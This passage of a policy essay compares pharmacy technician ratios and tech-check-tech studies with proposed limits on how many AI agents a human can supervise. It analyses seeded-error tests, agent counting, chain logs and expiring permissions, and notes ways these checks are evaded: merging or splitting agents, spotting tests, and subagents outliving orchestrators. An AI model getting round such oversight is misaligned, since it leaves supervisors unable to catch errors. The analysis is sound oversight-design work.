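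*Pharmacy Technician Ratio Requirements* (Broughel and Yatsyshina, 2021) reports that a state commission concluded that ratios based simply on the type of pharmacy were arbitrary and might hold back new ways of working. *Some pharmacists say ratios are unnecessary*, an earlier, undated newsletter article that cites a 1996–1997 survey, describes Washington's board as trying to let pharmacy directors set their own ratios. Richard Fry, of the Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy, supported the change but warned that giving technicians more responsibility without better technology could spread pharmacists too thin.

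Under a rule like Washington's, regulators would have to decide only whether the invoice department's supervisor could cope, not whether the department had 3 agents or 39. But the word "satisfactorily" makes the rule hard to apply. An inspector who finds one pharmacist with nine technicians can't tell from the rule whether the manager has broken it, and might have little evidence either way until something went wrong.

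### Central-fill pharmacies in Texas

Texas kept its ratio for most pharmacies but dropped it for central-fill pharmacies. In its 2024 petition, the Texas Federation of Drug Stores argued that the ratio forced these pharmacies to hire extra pharmacists even when there wasn't enough supervisory work for them. Central-fill pharmacies use barcode scanning, and some have a lock that stops the system if a technician doesn't follow the procedure for restocking a machine. Their pharmacists only check filled prescriptions and supervise staff.

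The federation suggested that the state board either exempt these pharmacies from the ratio or let the pharmacist in charge of each one choose the number. The board had already dropped the ratio for another class of pharmacy that does centralised work.

*New Rules To Impact Texas Pharmacies* (Collins, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the board chose to exempt central-fill pharmacies that don't deal directly with patients from the limit of six technicians per pharmacist. As Collins describes the rule, a pharmacy qualifies by having no direct contact with patients and doesn't have to show that it makes few errors. That seems a weak test, since the federation's main safety argument was about the scanning and automation.

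Even with the exemption, a pharmacist may still have to check every prescription. The Texas rules for this general class of pharmacy reserve the final check to a pharmacist. If central-fill pharmacies still have to follow that rule, adding technicians doesn't let any bottle skip the check, although it may leave the pharmacist less time for each one. A similar rule for agents would drop the cap on the number of agents but still require a person to approve every irreversible action, so the pace of approvals would still need a limit.

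### California's pharmacist-in-charge

One version of California's AB 1503 would have let the pharmacist-in-charge decide how many technicians to allow per pharmacist, up to a maximum of four, according to the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *AB 1503* (2025). It would also have required the state pharmacy board to write regulations protecting that decision from "inappropriate pressure or coercion" by owners and managers.

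The final law, the California Legislature's *CA AB1503*, is stricter on both points. It sets the ceiling at three and bans anyone else from interfering with the pharmacist-in-charge's "independent professional judgment" in setting the ratio, instead of leaving interference to later regulations. The pharmacist-in-charge must also arrange enough staff to prevent fatigue and distraction. This was optional before the law took effect in January 2026, according to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *The Role of the Pharmacist-in-Charge* (2025).

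The ceiling had been one technician for a pharmacy's first pharmacist and two for each additional one. Chain pharmacies had wanted to raise it for years. A California Senate background paper lists four failed bills between 2017 and 2024, proposing ratios of three, four or six. Opponents feared that chains would replace pharmacists with technicians, and that overworked pharmacists would have more people to supervise. A health workers' union opposed AB 1503 when the bill's proposed ceiling was still four. In a statement quoted in the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), it called the new supervisory burden "orders of magnitude greater", although going from one technician to four is a fourfold increase.

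In 2024, the California State Board of Pharmacy considered leaving the decision to the pharmacist-in-charge. According to its *Licensing Committee Report* (2024), committee members worried that these pharmacists didn't have enough autonomy to set staffing. The committee preferred a ceiling of two technicians and a right to refuse the second.

The enacted law includes that right. A pharmacist who thinks a second technician would interfere with the job may refuse to supervise one, but must explain why in writing within 24 hours of the schedule being posted. The employer may not punish a refusal made in good faith. The clause still mentions only a second technician, although the ceiling is now three. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Organizational Development Committee* (2026) records that the board's staff proposed updating it in January 2026.

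California restrains employers in several other ways. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 4113.7* bars chain pharmacies from setting quotas for their pharmacists, with a fine of up to $150,000 for any violation that results from a written policy or that a manager expressly encouraged. It is unclear how well such protections work. The California State Board of Pharmacy (2024) reported that company software had prevented some pharmacists from dispensing medicines they considered appropriate. The board had recently changed its conduct rules to stop employers overriding pharmacists' judgement, but found that it was still happening. Those cases concerned treatment, but an employer that overrides pharmacists' judgement about treatment may well override their judgement about staffing too.

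Someone who supervises AI agents would usually have much less protection than a pharmacist. A pharmacist-in-charge could lose their licence, which is a reason to resist an unsafe instruction, and can complain to a state board. The invoice department's supervisor has no licence or board, and if they objected to overseeing 39 agents, the company could give the job to someone who didn't. Leaving the number to the supervisor would require at least a right to refuse and a regulator willing to enforce it. A legal ceiling would also help, because a supervisor who refused to exceed it could cite the law instead of defending a personal opinion.

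### Whether ratios make pharmacies safer

Broughel and Yatsyshina wrote their paper for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours less regulation. They found that between 2016 and 2020, the number of states without a technician ratio rose from 18 to 22. Another nine states relaxed their ratios, and only Tennessee made its ratio stricter. At least seven states also loosened or suspended their ratios during the COVID-19 pandemic.

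Broughel and Yatsyshina conclude from this that greater risks to patients "do not seem to have materialized", but they compared only the states' rules, not dispensing errors, injuries or complaints. The paper provides good evidence that states were moving away from strict ratios but almost none about what happened to patients.

Their stronger claim is that there is "little or no academic evidence" that the public needs ratios for protection. The union that opposed AB 1503 predicted serious medication errors, but it cited no error rates in its quoted statement either. Both sides' arguments are plausible, because another technician can free the pharmacist from counting pills but also fills more bottles for the pharmacist to check. The first technician probably helps more than the fourth, so both sides could be right about different pharmacies.

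Besides making claims about errors, pharmacists who defend ratios see them as protection from employers who could save money by hiring technicians instead of pharmacists. This is partly about their own jobs, but it also matters to patients if a pharmacist can't safely refuse more work. Even so, in a March 2024 survey of about 4,500 Californian pharmacists, managers and non-managers agreed that one technician per pharmacist was too few for a community pharmacy, and most respondents favoured two. The legislature chose three. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show that two or three is safe.

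Better evidence may come from California. Community pharmacies there must report every medication error within 14 days of discovering it. Researchers could compare errors per prescription before and after January 2026, in pharmacies that added technicians and in those that didn't. The individual reports are confidential, so researchers would need cooperation from the board or the organisation that collects them. They would also have to allow for pharmacies becoming more willing to report.

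### How a seeded-error test works

Seeded-error tests put known mistakes in a supervisor's review queue to measure directly whether the supervisor catches them. Neither a ratio nor a manager's assurance shows this. The mistakes can be invented or taken from earlier bad outputs and near misses. Reid and colleagues recommend these tests for organisations that run several agents.

The tester already knows the right answer when the mistake is invented, but for a case from the company's records, someone must first work it out with ample time and resources. The company then compares these answers with what its reviewers catch under their normal workload to get an idea of which known kinds of failure they miss.

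In the invoice department, a tester might change one digit of a supplier's bank account number or submit the same invoice twice under slightly different references. The software would mix these payments in with the real ones, but it would have to block them from reaching the bank even if the supervisor approved them. Otherwise, a missed test would send real money to the wrong account.

The tester should insert the mistakes before the software decides which payments need review. That way, if the department has removed its approval step, the payments with mistakes will go through unseen and count as misses. A required catch rate therefore doesn't reward a company for reviewing less, as a cap on reviews does. The tester also has to count false alarms, because a supervisor who rejected every payment would have a perfect catch rate.

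### Finding the point where the catch rate drops

Reid and colleagues propose the comparison as a way to check oversight, but a regulator could also use it to set a limit. Suppose the invoice department gives its supervisor 100 seeded mistakes with no time limit, then 100 more at each of four speeds. These results are invented:

| Payments reviewed per hour | Mistakes caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
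| No time limit | 94 |
| 10 | 93 |
| 15 | 91 |
| 20 | 88 |
| 30 | 71 |

The supervisor misses six mistakes even with unlimited time. A lower workload wouldn't help with those, although training or a better review screen might. The additional misses come from the pace of the work.

A rule might require the catch rate to stay within 10 percentage points of the rate with no time limit, which here means at least 84%. The supervisor passes at 20 payments an hour and fails at 30, so the limit would be 20 unless the department tested a speed in between. The department has 30 payments an hour, so it would need a second supervisor. The rule would also need a minimum catch rate, because someone who caught 50% with unlimited time and 45% in a hurry would pass the comparison.

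If 1% of real payments are wrong and the supervisor catches real mistakes as often as seeded ones, then with this drop the supervisor would miss about 3.6 times as many bad payments when the workload is 1.5 times as large. In 100 hours at 20 payments an hour, 20 of the 2,000 payments would be wrong and the supervisor would miss 2.4 of them on average. At 30 an hour, 30 of the 3,000 would be wrong and the supervisor would miss 8.7.

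Screeners in the slide study missed more when they hurried. The effect of hurrying on payment checks could be smaller or larger, so each workplace would need its own test.

The department could also convert its result into another counting unit. Each of its 3 orchestrators generates 10 payments an hour, so a limit of 20 payments an hour equals a limit of 2 orchestrators. This conversion holds only at that rate, but the payment limit would still apply if the orchestrators sped up. The department could retest whenever its agents or its review screen changed.

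One hundred mistakes at each speed is a small sample. If a supervisor catches 88 of them, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be 82%, which would fail. If one payment in 50 is a test, a supervisor who reviews 160 payments a day sees about three tests a day, and collecting 100 results at that speed would take about 31 working days. Collecting 400 would halve the margin of error but take 125 working days.

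The department could finish sooner by planting more mistakes, but then the supervisor might start to expect them and look harder than usual.

### Whether reviewers would spot the tests

The most obvious objection is that supervisors would learn to recognise the planted mistakes. An unfamiliar supplier or a suspiciously round amount could give the test away. Supervisors would then catch nearly every planted mistake while missing real ones, so the limit would be too high.

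Replaying near misses with the names and dates changed should help make the tests realistic, because these cases come from real work. The tester can also ask reviewers afterwards to guess which payments were tests. If they guess better than chance, the tests need to be more realistic.

Companies would also have a reason to make the tests easy, much as the German banks had a reason to report low default risk. An outside auditor should therefore choose the mistakes and keep them secret from managers as well as reviewers.

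It may even help for supervisors to know about the testing, because a supervisor who knows that any payment could be a test has a reason to look at all of them. That would probably work only if the tests continued all year. With a single annual test, a company could lighten the workload for that week and record a higher catch rate than its supervisors achieve in ordinary weeks.

### Rare failures

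A tester can plant only mistakes that somebody has thought of. The worst failures may be new, or may involve several agents whose individual actions all look reasonable, so that no single payment in the queue would reveal the problem.

Reid and colleagues recommend a different test for this. Reviewers take a sample of completed jobs and try to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. The company measures how accurate the reconstructions are, how long they take, and how many handoffs between agents the reviewers miss. This shows whether reviewers understand the system, and that understanding should help them notice something odd. The test can't show that they would catch a failure nobody has seen before.

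Seeded errors are therefore better at showing that a workload is too heavy than at showing that it is safe. A supervisor who misses an altered bank account while reviewing 30 payments an hour is unlikely to notice subtler errors at that speed, but one who catches every altered account might still miss a new kind of fraud. For actions that could do severe damage, a good test result shouldn't be enough to justify removing other safeguards, such as a second approver.

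### Small firms

Small firms might not have enough work to test their oversight. If a shop's agent makes 10 payments a day and one in 50 is a seeded error, the owner sees one test a week. Collecting 100 results would take about 500 working days, or nearly two years, and by then the shop would probably be using different software.

The company that supplies the agents could pool results from many small customers and publish a limit for its review screen. The pooled results would show how well a typical customer does, but a particular shopkeeper might be much more or less careful. The supplier would also want the limit to look generous, so it would need an outside auditor, just as a large company would.

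Alternatively, the law could set a cautious default number and let a company exceed it by proving that its oversight works. Pharmacy law has had similar arrangements. In the 2020 rules that Broughel and Yatsyshina list, North Carolina allowed more than two technicians per pharmacist only if the state board approved and each additional technician was certified. Georgia let hospitals apply to exceed three technicians per pharmacist. Neither entry lists a measured catch rate as a condition of approval, but a regulator could require one.

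Large companies could then qualify for a higher limit through testing, while most small ones would stay at the default. The default would still need a counting unit, one that a company without an auditor or compliance department could apply correctly.

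## What counts as one agent when agents start others or are merged

A small firm with a default limit of ten agents would soon have to decide whether an orchestrator with 12 subagents is one agent or 13. People who favour different counting units tend to answer differently because they disagree about whether reorganising the same work should change the count. Someone who counts agents can argue that 13 are harder to follow than one, so dividing a job among them should raise the count. Those who count payments or minutes of review can reply that the supervisor is responsible for the same payments either way, so the count should not change.

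Existing law does little to settle what counts as one agent. Roughly speaking, the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as software that can run with some autonomy and infers from its inputs what outputs to produce. A single subagent seems to fit that definition, and so do all 39 instances in the invoice department taken together. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on the unstated assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that responsibility for it divides cleanly among the companies involved. Agents fit both assumptions poorly. Srinivasan (2026) similarly objects that the liability rules lawmakers are now writing are designed for a single agent, even though companies already combine agents from several suppliers.

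### How an orchestrator runs a job

In Claude Science, Anthropic's software for researchers, for example, a coordinating agent starts specialist subagents, and a reviewer agent checks their results before the researcher gets them, according to R&D World. Anthropic says the specialist agents query scientific sources. For a large analysis, such as predicting how a protein folds, the software drafts a plan and needs the researcher's permission before it uses new computing resources. It then submits the job to anywhere from one graphics processor to hundreds.

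Most orchestrators work in roughly the same way. The orchestrator receives a request, divides it into parts and lists them. For each part, the harness starts a new instance and gives it instructions, the documents it needs and a set of permissions. That subagent then runs its own loop of planning, acting and observing. When it finishes, it returns a result, which is usually much shorter than the record of its work. The orchestrator combines the results and may start more subagents to fill gaps. The harness ends finished subagents, and their working memory disappears unless the software has saved it.

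An orchestrator in the invoice department might share 20 invoices among its 12 subagents. One subagent might find that a supplier's bank details have changed since last month and take forty actions to work out why. It may then send the orchestrator a single line saying that the invoice is ready to pay. A supervisor who watches only the orchestrator will see that line but none of the forty actions.

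The number of instances can also depend on how long each one lasts. If every subagent runs for five minutes and is then replaced, each orchestrator has 12 subagents running at any moment but 144 over an hour. The department would have 39 instances at once and 3 + (3 × 144) = 435 over the hour. Both counts are correct, so a cap on agents has to specify whether it limits the number running at once or the number started.

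Copying makes agents hard to count in a different way. When a researcher forks a Claude Science session, two sessions continue from the same history. A rule could count them as one old agent and one new one, or as two new ones. Arbel and colleagues list such branching among six reasons why AI agents are hard to tell apart. They borrow the problem from philosophers, who have debated it about people without settling it.

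### The scale in 2026

The largest group of agents that any developer described in 2026 was probably the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives its size as about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. A group of nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, in about 50 hours.

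During the Navier–Stokes work, the agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about eight and a half every second. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take one person 7,500 hours, more than three and a half years of full-time work.

OpenAI describes groups of agents that could message one another, but doesn't mention an orchestrator in charge of them. Its researchers gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems, and used the coding tool Codex to share the most useful ideas between groups. Under a cap that counted only orchestrators, the count might have been zero.

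OpenAI also switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. A rule would have to specify whether these were still the same agents or new ones. If a cap limited the number of agents started, counting them as new could raise the total from 10,000 to 20,000 even though the group had not grown.

Anthropic used about 950 agents for 21 hours to search for new enzymes, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). The agents were instances of Claude Code (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*). They surveyed enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, using a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Anthropic's scientists gave only "high-level" direction, according to the company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*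 (2026).

Under a cap of ten agents per supervisor, the enzyme search would have needed 95 supervisors and the Navier–Stokes group 1,000. If all 950 agents in the enzyme search ran for the full 21 hours, they did 19,950 agent-hours of work. A single agent working at the same pace could do that work in about 2.3 years and would need only one supervisor. With a fast enough model, it could finish in the same 21 hours.

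### The splitting test and the merging test

Two tests show whether a counting unit depends on how a company arranges its agents. The splitting test counts the orchestrators but not their subagents. If the total falls, a company can get under the cap by dividing its work among subagents. The merging test replaces all the agents with one that does the same work. If the total falls, a company can get under the cap by giving one agent more to do.

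In the invoice department, suppose that the orchestrators take only 120 of the 2,400 actions themselves and that a merged agent would make 1,000 fewer look-ups because it would open each record only once.

| Counting unit | Original count | Orchestrators only | One merged agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 39 | 3 | 1 |
| Concurrent tasks | 60 | 3, or 60 if each invoice counts | About 41 |
| Actions | 2,400 | 120 | 1,400 |
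| Payments reviewed | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Minutes of review | About 132 | About 132 | About 127 |

The agent count fails both tests badly. It falls from 39 to 1 after the merger, but the merged agent still makes 30 payments an hour, and each one still takes 4 minutes to check. Under a cap of ten agents, one person could supervise ten such agents, whose 300 payments an hour would take 20 hours to check. A defender can reply that the fall is correct because the supervisor now has one working memory and one record to follow. That probably does make the work less confusing, but it doesn't reduce the time spent checking payments.

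Concurrent tasks do better, though they don't fully pass the merging test, for a reason that is easy to miss. By a standard result in queueing theory called Little's law:

average number of open tasks = tasks started per hour × hours each one stays open

Suppose again that 40 of the 60 open tasks are waiting for suppliers and 20 are active. If the department starts 60 active tasks an hour and each stays open for 20 minutes, then 60 × 1/3 = 20 are open on average. A fast merged agent that took them one at a time, at a minute each, would have 60 × 1/60 = 1 open. The total would fall from 60 to 41, which is within the cap of 50, although the department would complete as many tasks as before. Some of this improvement is real, because fewer tasks could need the supervisor at the same moment, but the number of payments to check would not change.

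Counting payments reviewed and counting minutes of review both pass the two tests, as long as each payment counts as one review no matter which agent made it. The minutes fall slightly because the merged agent needs fewer spot checks, which reduces the supervisor's actual work.

The problem shown by the splitting test is easy to fix for actions too. A bank's own records list every payment, whether an orchestrator or a subagent sent it, so a count taken from the bank and the database is again 2,400. The merging result is harder to fix, and it isn't clear that it should be fixed, because opening a record once instead of ten times is an improvement.

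### What the number says about the group

A headcount would still be useful if groups of the same size could do roughly the same things. Experiments published in December 2026 suggest that they can't. Lattimer and colleagues gave the model GPT-6.1 Sol 23 of the hardest problems from ArXivMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and organised its agents in different ways:

| Organisation | Share of problems solved | Problems solved out of 23 |
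|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% | 8 |
| Team of four | 57% | 13 |
| Organisation working in phases | 78% | 18 |

Left to themselves, the agents tended to stick to one line of reasoning. The phased organisation made them explore alternatives, and a team checked each promising answer.

Twenty-three problems is a small sample, and part of the gain may have come from using more agents or more computing. The ten-agent comparison described earlier better isolates the effect of team structure, because nothing else changed. Lattimer and colleagues also point out that agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a team of them has less independent judgement than a team of people. An answer that ten copies agree on may therefore be little more reliable than an answer from one.

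Adding agents doesn't have a predictable effect either. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a sceptical essay about whether swarms could speed up AI research, Naam (2026) argues that more agents mostly add speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the group grows. OpenAI's result shows that a very large group can still do something remarkable. But if Naam is even partly right, a group of 100 agents may be far less than ten times as capable as a group of ten.

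These results undermine one argument for a headcount, which is that it at least limits the power of the group one person can supervise. They don't measure how hard the groups were to supervise.

### Adding related agents together

The obvious fix for splitting is to count every descendant. An orchestrator would count as one agent, and so would each subagent it starts, each subagent those start, and so on. The invoice department would then have 39 agents however it described them.

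American banking law has a similar rule for cash. Banks must report cash transactions above a threshold, long set at $10,000, which a customer could otherwise avoid by making several smaller deposits. Under 31 CFR 1010.313, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than the threshold in one business day. Three such deposits of $4,000 total $12,000, so the bank must report them. The bank must include transactions at all its domestic branches, and it totals cash paid in separately from cash taken out. A separate statute makes it a crime to split up transactions to avoid the report.

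An equivalent rule for agents would add up all the instances working for one supervisor, whichever program started them. It could also copy the ban on deliberate splitting, so that an inspector could act against a company that hid its subagents under a new name.

But the cash rule works better than its equivalent for agents would, because dollars add up to the same total however the customer divides them. Three deposits of $4,000 are treated the same as one of $12,000. Agents have no fixed size, so 39 small agents count as 39, while one large agent that does all their work counts as 1. A rule that adds up related units therefore prevents splitting for any unit, but it prevents merging only if the total stays the same however the work is divided. Payments meet that condition, and so do minutes of review, at least roughly.

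Counting descendants is also hard when they belong to somebody else. Suppose one of the department's orchestrators sends a query to a credit-checking company, whose agent starts five subagents to answer it. The department might count only its own 39 agents, 40 if it includes the agent it contacted, or 45 if it also includes the subagents. It can't see the subagents unless the other company reports them. Srinivasan describes this kind of arrangement as the emerging norm and notes that OpenAI and Google both supply software for connecting agents from different companies.

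The cash rule has the same gap. A customer who deposits $6,000 at each of two banks may be breaking the law against splitting deposits, but neither bank has to add the other's deposit to its own.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three kinds by how much common governance the agents have, which is a good guide to where counting descendants would work. In the first, one organisation controls every agent and can count them all. In the second, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, which could require each member to report its subagents. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. There, a company can count only the agents it runs itself, and a sensible rule would probably require no more than that.

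### Limits on subagents

A platform could instead limit how many subagents each orchestrator may start. The software would block any beyond the limit, so nobody would need to count them afterwards. Some products already have a maximum for technical or commercial reasons. Arbel and colleagues quote the Chinese company Moonshot, which advertised that its Kimi K2.5 model could direct "up to 100 sub-agents".

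A maximum of 100 subagents per orchestrator does little to limit how many instances a supervisor oversees. Someone allowed ten orchestrators could have 10 + (10 × 100) = 1,010 instances. If each subagent could start 100 more, a single orchestrator could bring the total to 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101, about as many as worked on Navier–Stokes. A limit on subagents therefore also needs a limit on the number of generations. The simplest would be to stop subagents from starting others.

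A company could still run orchestrators on two platforms, and each platform would have records only of its own. A tight limit also encourages companies to merge agents. If the platform allowed 3 subagents per orchestrator instead of 12, the invoice department could comply by giving each remaining subagent four times as many invoices. It would then have 12 instances instead of 39 but still make 30 payments an hour.

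### Identifiers tied to a person

Both repairs would be easier to enforce if each instance had an identifier that named the person responsible for it. The certificate that Arbel and colleagues propose, described earlier, could serve this purpose. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a shorter version of the proposal, adds that owners would have to disclose who they are and publicly record any change in ownership.

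However, an agent's owner isn't necessarily its supervisor. The invoice department's agents would have the same owner at noon and at midnight, but a different person would be on duty. An identifier used to enforce a cap would have to be reassigned to the new supervisor at each shift change, and the software would have to block the reassignment if that supervisor was already at the limit.

An identifier also does not establish how many agents there are. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another. A court may need only thin identity to make a human pay for damage. A cap on agents needs both, because it must specify where one agent ends and the next begins.

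They address the second problem by counting a collection of AI instances as one agent if it behaves as though it were pursuing a single coherent set of goals. This makes sense for deciding whom to penalize. In their example, twins are each content as long as either of them succeeds, so punishing only one deters neither. But by the same reasoning, 39 instances that all work to pay the same company's invoices correctly could be one agent. A supervisor would still have 39 working memories to keep up with, so the legal theory that makes the most sense for punishment could give a useless number for a cap.

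Giving every running instance its own identifier avoids the philosophy, but the merged agent would need only one.

### Logs of the whole chain

A chain log shows how the agents listed by identifier are related. For each instance, it would record which agent started it, when it started and stopped, which person was responsible, and what it did. An inspector could trace a wrong payment to the subagent that sent it, then to the orchestrator that gave the instruction, and finally to the supervisor on duty.

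The log has to outlast the agents. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the home internet connection, the small agents are gone by the time the FBI arrives, and the surviving records contain the name of one agent that nobody will claim. If the software had recorded each agent's parent when that agent started, the investigators would at least know which agent to ask about next. The log would also have to work across companies, which may require common standards. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the infrastructure that researchers and standards bodies have yet to supply.

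A chain log would let an inspector recalculate the count under any unit. It would show both the 435 instances that ran during the invoice hour and the 39 that ran at once. But the log doesn't limit anything by itself, and a complete record can easily be too long for anyone to read, as the 2.7 million messages show.

Merging agents makes the log less informative. When an orchestrator hands a subagent an invoice, the log records both the instruction and the result. A merged agent can do the same work without a handoff, so the log may show that it opened the invoice and paid it, but much less about what happened in between. The company could require the merged agent to write down its reasons before each payment, but the supervisor would have to trust that those were its real reasons.

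### Ending subagents with their orchestrator

Subagents can keep running after the agent that started them stops. If one of the department's three orchestrators crashes, its 12 subagents might carry on making payments with nothing to collect their results. A count of orchestrators would drop from 3 to 2 even though the department had more to supervise.

One way to prevent this is to give subagents permissions that expire. Each permission could last one minute, and the orchestrator would keep renewing it while the orchestrator was running. If the orchestrator stopped, all 12 subagents would stop within a minute. The orchestrators' own permissions could expire in the same way if no supervisor was on duty.

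Stopping the subagents abruptly could leave payments half recorded unless they are allowed to finish their current invoice. This repair also doesn't affect the credit-checking company's agents, which would keep working until their own software stopped them. An orchestrator that runs for months could keep its subagents running for just as long, so the repair removes abandoned agents but doesn't limit the others.

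### What is left after merging

A merged agent complies with all of these rules. It has no descendants to count, uses none of its subagent allowance, carries one identifier, has a short chain in the log and leaves nothing running when it stops. A company could therefore avoid most of the rules' constraints by buying a more capable model and giving it all the work. It might do so even without wanting to avoid the rules, because one agent was cheaper to run.

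Every agent needs computing power, and CLS Blue Sky Blog treats that need as the law's main source of leverage over agents. A cap on computing might be hard to escape by merging agents, because one agent doing the work of 39 might well use about as much computing as the 39 would. But computing is a poor guide to how much there is to supervise. A long calculation that changes nothing could use up the whole cap, while a payment to the wrong account might need hardly any computing. Naam reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before while running only 1.6 times as many experiments.

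Merging agents can also make the work riskier in ways no count would show. Accountants usually try to prevent the same person from both editing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier, because anyone who can do both can redirect money alone. With 39 agents, the department can give one subagent permission to edit and another permission to pay, but a merged agent needs both. If it mistakes a fraudulent email for a genuine change of bank details, it can update the record and send the money without another agent handling the invoice. Merging would also remove the separate reviewer that products like Claude Science include, unless the company kept one.

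A rule could deal with this directly by forbidding any agent to hold certain pairs of permissions. The invoice department would then need at least two agents, or one agent and a person who approved every change to bank details. The rule wouldn't limit how much work either agent did, so the supervisor could still face 300 payments an hour.

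## How delegated checking changes the count: technicians who check technicians

A supervisor who faces 300 payments an hour could have other agents check them, and then check those agents from time to time. People who favour different counting units disagree about this arrangement too. If a supervisor with ten checkers supervises only those ten agents, a cap of ten permits the arrangement, however many agents the checkers watch. If the supervisor still supervises all the work the checkers review, the cap has to count that work somehow.

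Pharmacies have tried similar delegation for decades. In tech-check-tech, or "technician product verification" in recent rules, a trained technician verifies what another technician has filled, a job that most American states have reserved for pharmacists. The pharmacist then checks only a sample of the products.

### From hospital trials to community pharmacies

The early trials were in hospitals, where technicians pack individually wrapped doses for each patient. Researchers were comparing pharmacists and technicians as checkers by 1978, according to *Pharmacy Technician Refill Checking* (1994). Klammer and Ensom report in that paper on their trial at a Vancouver hospital, where pharmacists left 20 errors in 1,960 refills and a trained technician left 6 in 2,376. Most of the errors pharmacists left involved labels or the number of doses. Pharmacists and technicians did about equally well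 at checking intravenous mixtures. However, only one technician checked the refills, and everyone knew they were being assessed.

Klammer and Ensom also surveyed large Canadian hospitals. About a quarter of those that replied let technicians check medicines made in bulk, but only 3% let them check chemotherapy, where a mistake could do the most harm.

Some California pharmacists opposed letting technicians check other technicians' work because of its effect on pharmacists' jobs. *Technicians checking technicians* quotes a former president of a county pharmacists' association, who expected it to leave 600 to 700 pharmacists in the state "with less to do". Two Los Angeles hospitals still got permission for an experiment. *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication* (Ambrose, Saya and colleagues, 2002) found that technicians were 99.89% accurate and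 pharmacists 99.52%. *California accepts 'tech-check-tech' in hospitals* (Drug Topics) reports that the state board voted to allow the practice for hospital medication cassettes after hearing interim results.

Accuracy, the share of checked items that the checker got right, can mislead because most items are right before anyone checks them. If the technicians who fill prescriptions make one mistake in 1,000, a checker who approves everything without looking is 99.9% accurate. A better measure is the share of errors that the checker catches. Wilson (2002), in *Review of Tech-Check-Tech*, found ten studies that compared technicians with pharmacists, but only two gave this figure. In those two, technicians caught 97% of errors and pharmacists 94%. At the time, only four states allowed technicians to check other technicians' work in any form.

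### Iowa's seven pharmacies

Technician checking came later to community pharmacies. Iowa began the first statewide pilot in June 2014 with seven pharmacies, and at first it covered only refills. *Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice* (Andreski, Martin and colleagues, 2020) summarises the results after 18 months. Errors remained in 0.27% of the prescriptions that pharmacists had checked and 0.51% of those that technicians had checked. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.513), but this does not show that the two groups were equally good, because the technicians' rate was nearly double and seven pharmacies are too few to rule out a real difference.

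Pharmacists' time changed more clearly. The share they spent on dispensing fell from 67% to 49%, and the share on patient care rose from 20% to 35%. New staff freed up some of that time. According to the Iowa Pharmacy Association's *A Pharmacy Pilot or Demonstration Research Project for a New Practice Model* (2016), six of the seven pharmacies added clerks or technicians during the project, and many needed one part-timer for 10 to 20 hours a week. In the last four months, the pharmacies used the new system only about 61% of the time, below their 75% goal, mainly because they were short of staff.

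### The Wisconsin pilot

Wisconsin's pilot produced the most favourable result. Sixteen pharmacies joined, three dropped out, and the other 13 sent in data for 2017. To get a baseline, each pharmacy had a second person recheck products that a pharmacist had verified. Once technicians took over verification, pharmacists audited a sample of their work.

| | Checked by pharmacists | Checked by technicians |
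|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions audited | 12,891 | 27,447 |
| Error rate, all prescriptions together | 0.16% | 0.01% |
| Average of the pharmacies' error rates | 0.19% | 0.03% |

The rates in the second row correspond to about 21 errors for the pharmacists and 3 for the technicians. The difference between the pharmacies' average rates was statistically significant (p = 0.020).

Each technician needed either 2,000 hours of experience or an accredited training course, plus at least six months with the organisation. Each then had to verify 1,000 prescriptions with no more than two mistakes (99.8% accuracy), while a pharmacist rechecked every one. After that, a pharmacist audited at least 5% of each technician's verifications every day. Technicians could not verify prescriptions they had filled themselves.

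Pharmacists still verified anything mixed on the premises, mailed or delivered, and any prescription for which someone had overridden the pharmacy's software. They also still judged whether each medicine suited the patient and advised the patient about it. The pharmacies told the state that they didn't intend to use the pilot to cut staff.

The study's results could have other explanations. It compared the same pharmacies before and after the change, with no control group, so anything else that improved during 2017 would also have helped the technicians' figures. The pharmacies reported their own errors. The organisers had picked them for an exemplary record in patient care, so ordinary pharmacies might do worse. Only the technicians had to pass a test first. Interns and technicians could do the second check at baseline, but only pharmacists could audit the technicians. If pharmacists really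 are worse at spotting these errors, as the study suggests, their audits may have missed some.

The data on pharmacists' time are much thinner, because only one pharmacy kept usable records throughout. The share of time its pharmacists spent on dispensing fell from 62% to 14%, while the share spent on patient care rose from 26% to 59%. Andreski and colleagues accept that other sites may have differed. The National Association of Chain Drug Stores, whose members would save money if technicians did more of the checking, helped pay for the study.

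Two other pilots had similar results. In *Evaluation of community pharmacy tech-check-tech as a strategy for practice advancement*, Fleagle Miller, Cesarz and Rough (2018) tested the practice in an outpatient and mail-order pharmacy. Technicians were 99.95% accurate and pharmacists 99.74%, but the researchers measured them differently, observing the pharmacists directly and having a pharmacist recheck the technicians' work. In Tennessee, 14 pharmacies had fewer undetected errors after adopting the practice, according to NACDS's *Optimizing Care Program Results*.

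A trained technician can probably check a filled bottle about as well as a pharmacist can. The evidence that technicians check better is weaker. None of these studies tested whether technicians could take over the pharmacist's judgement about the medicine itself.

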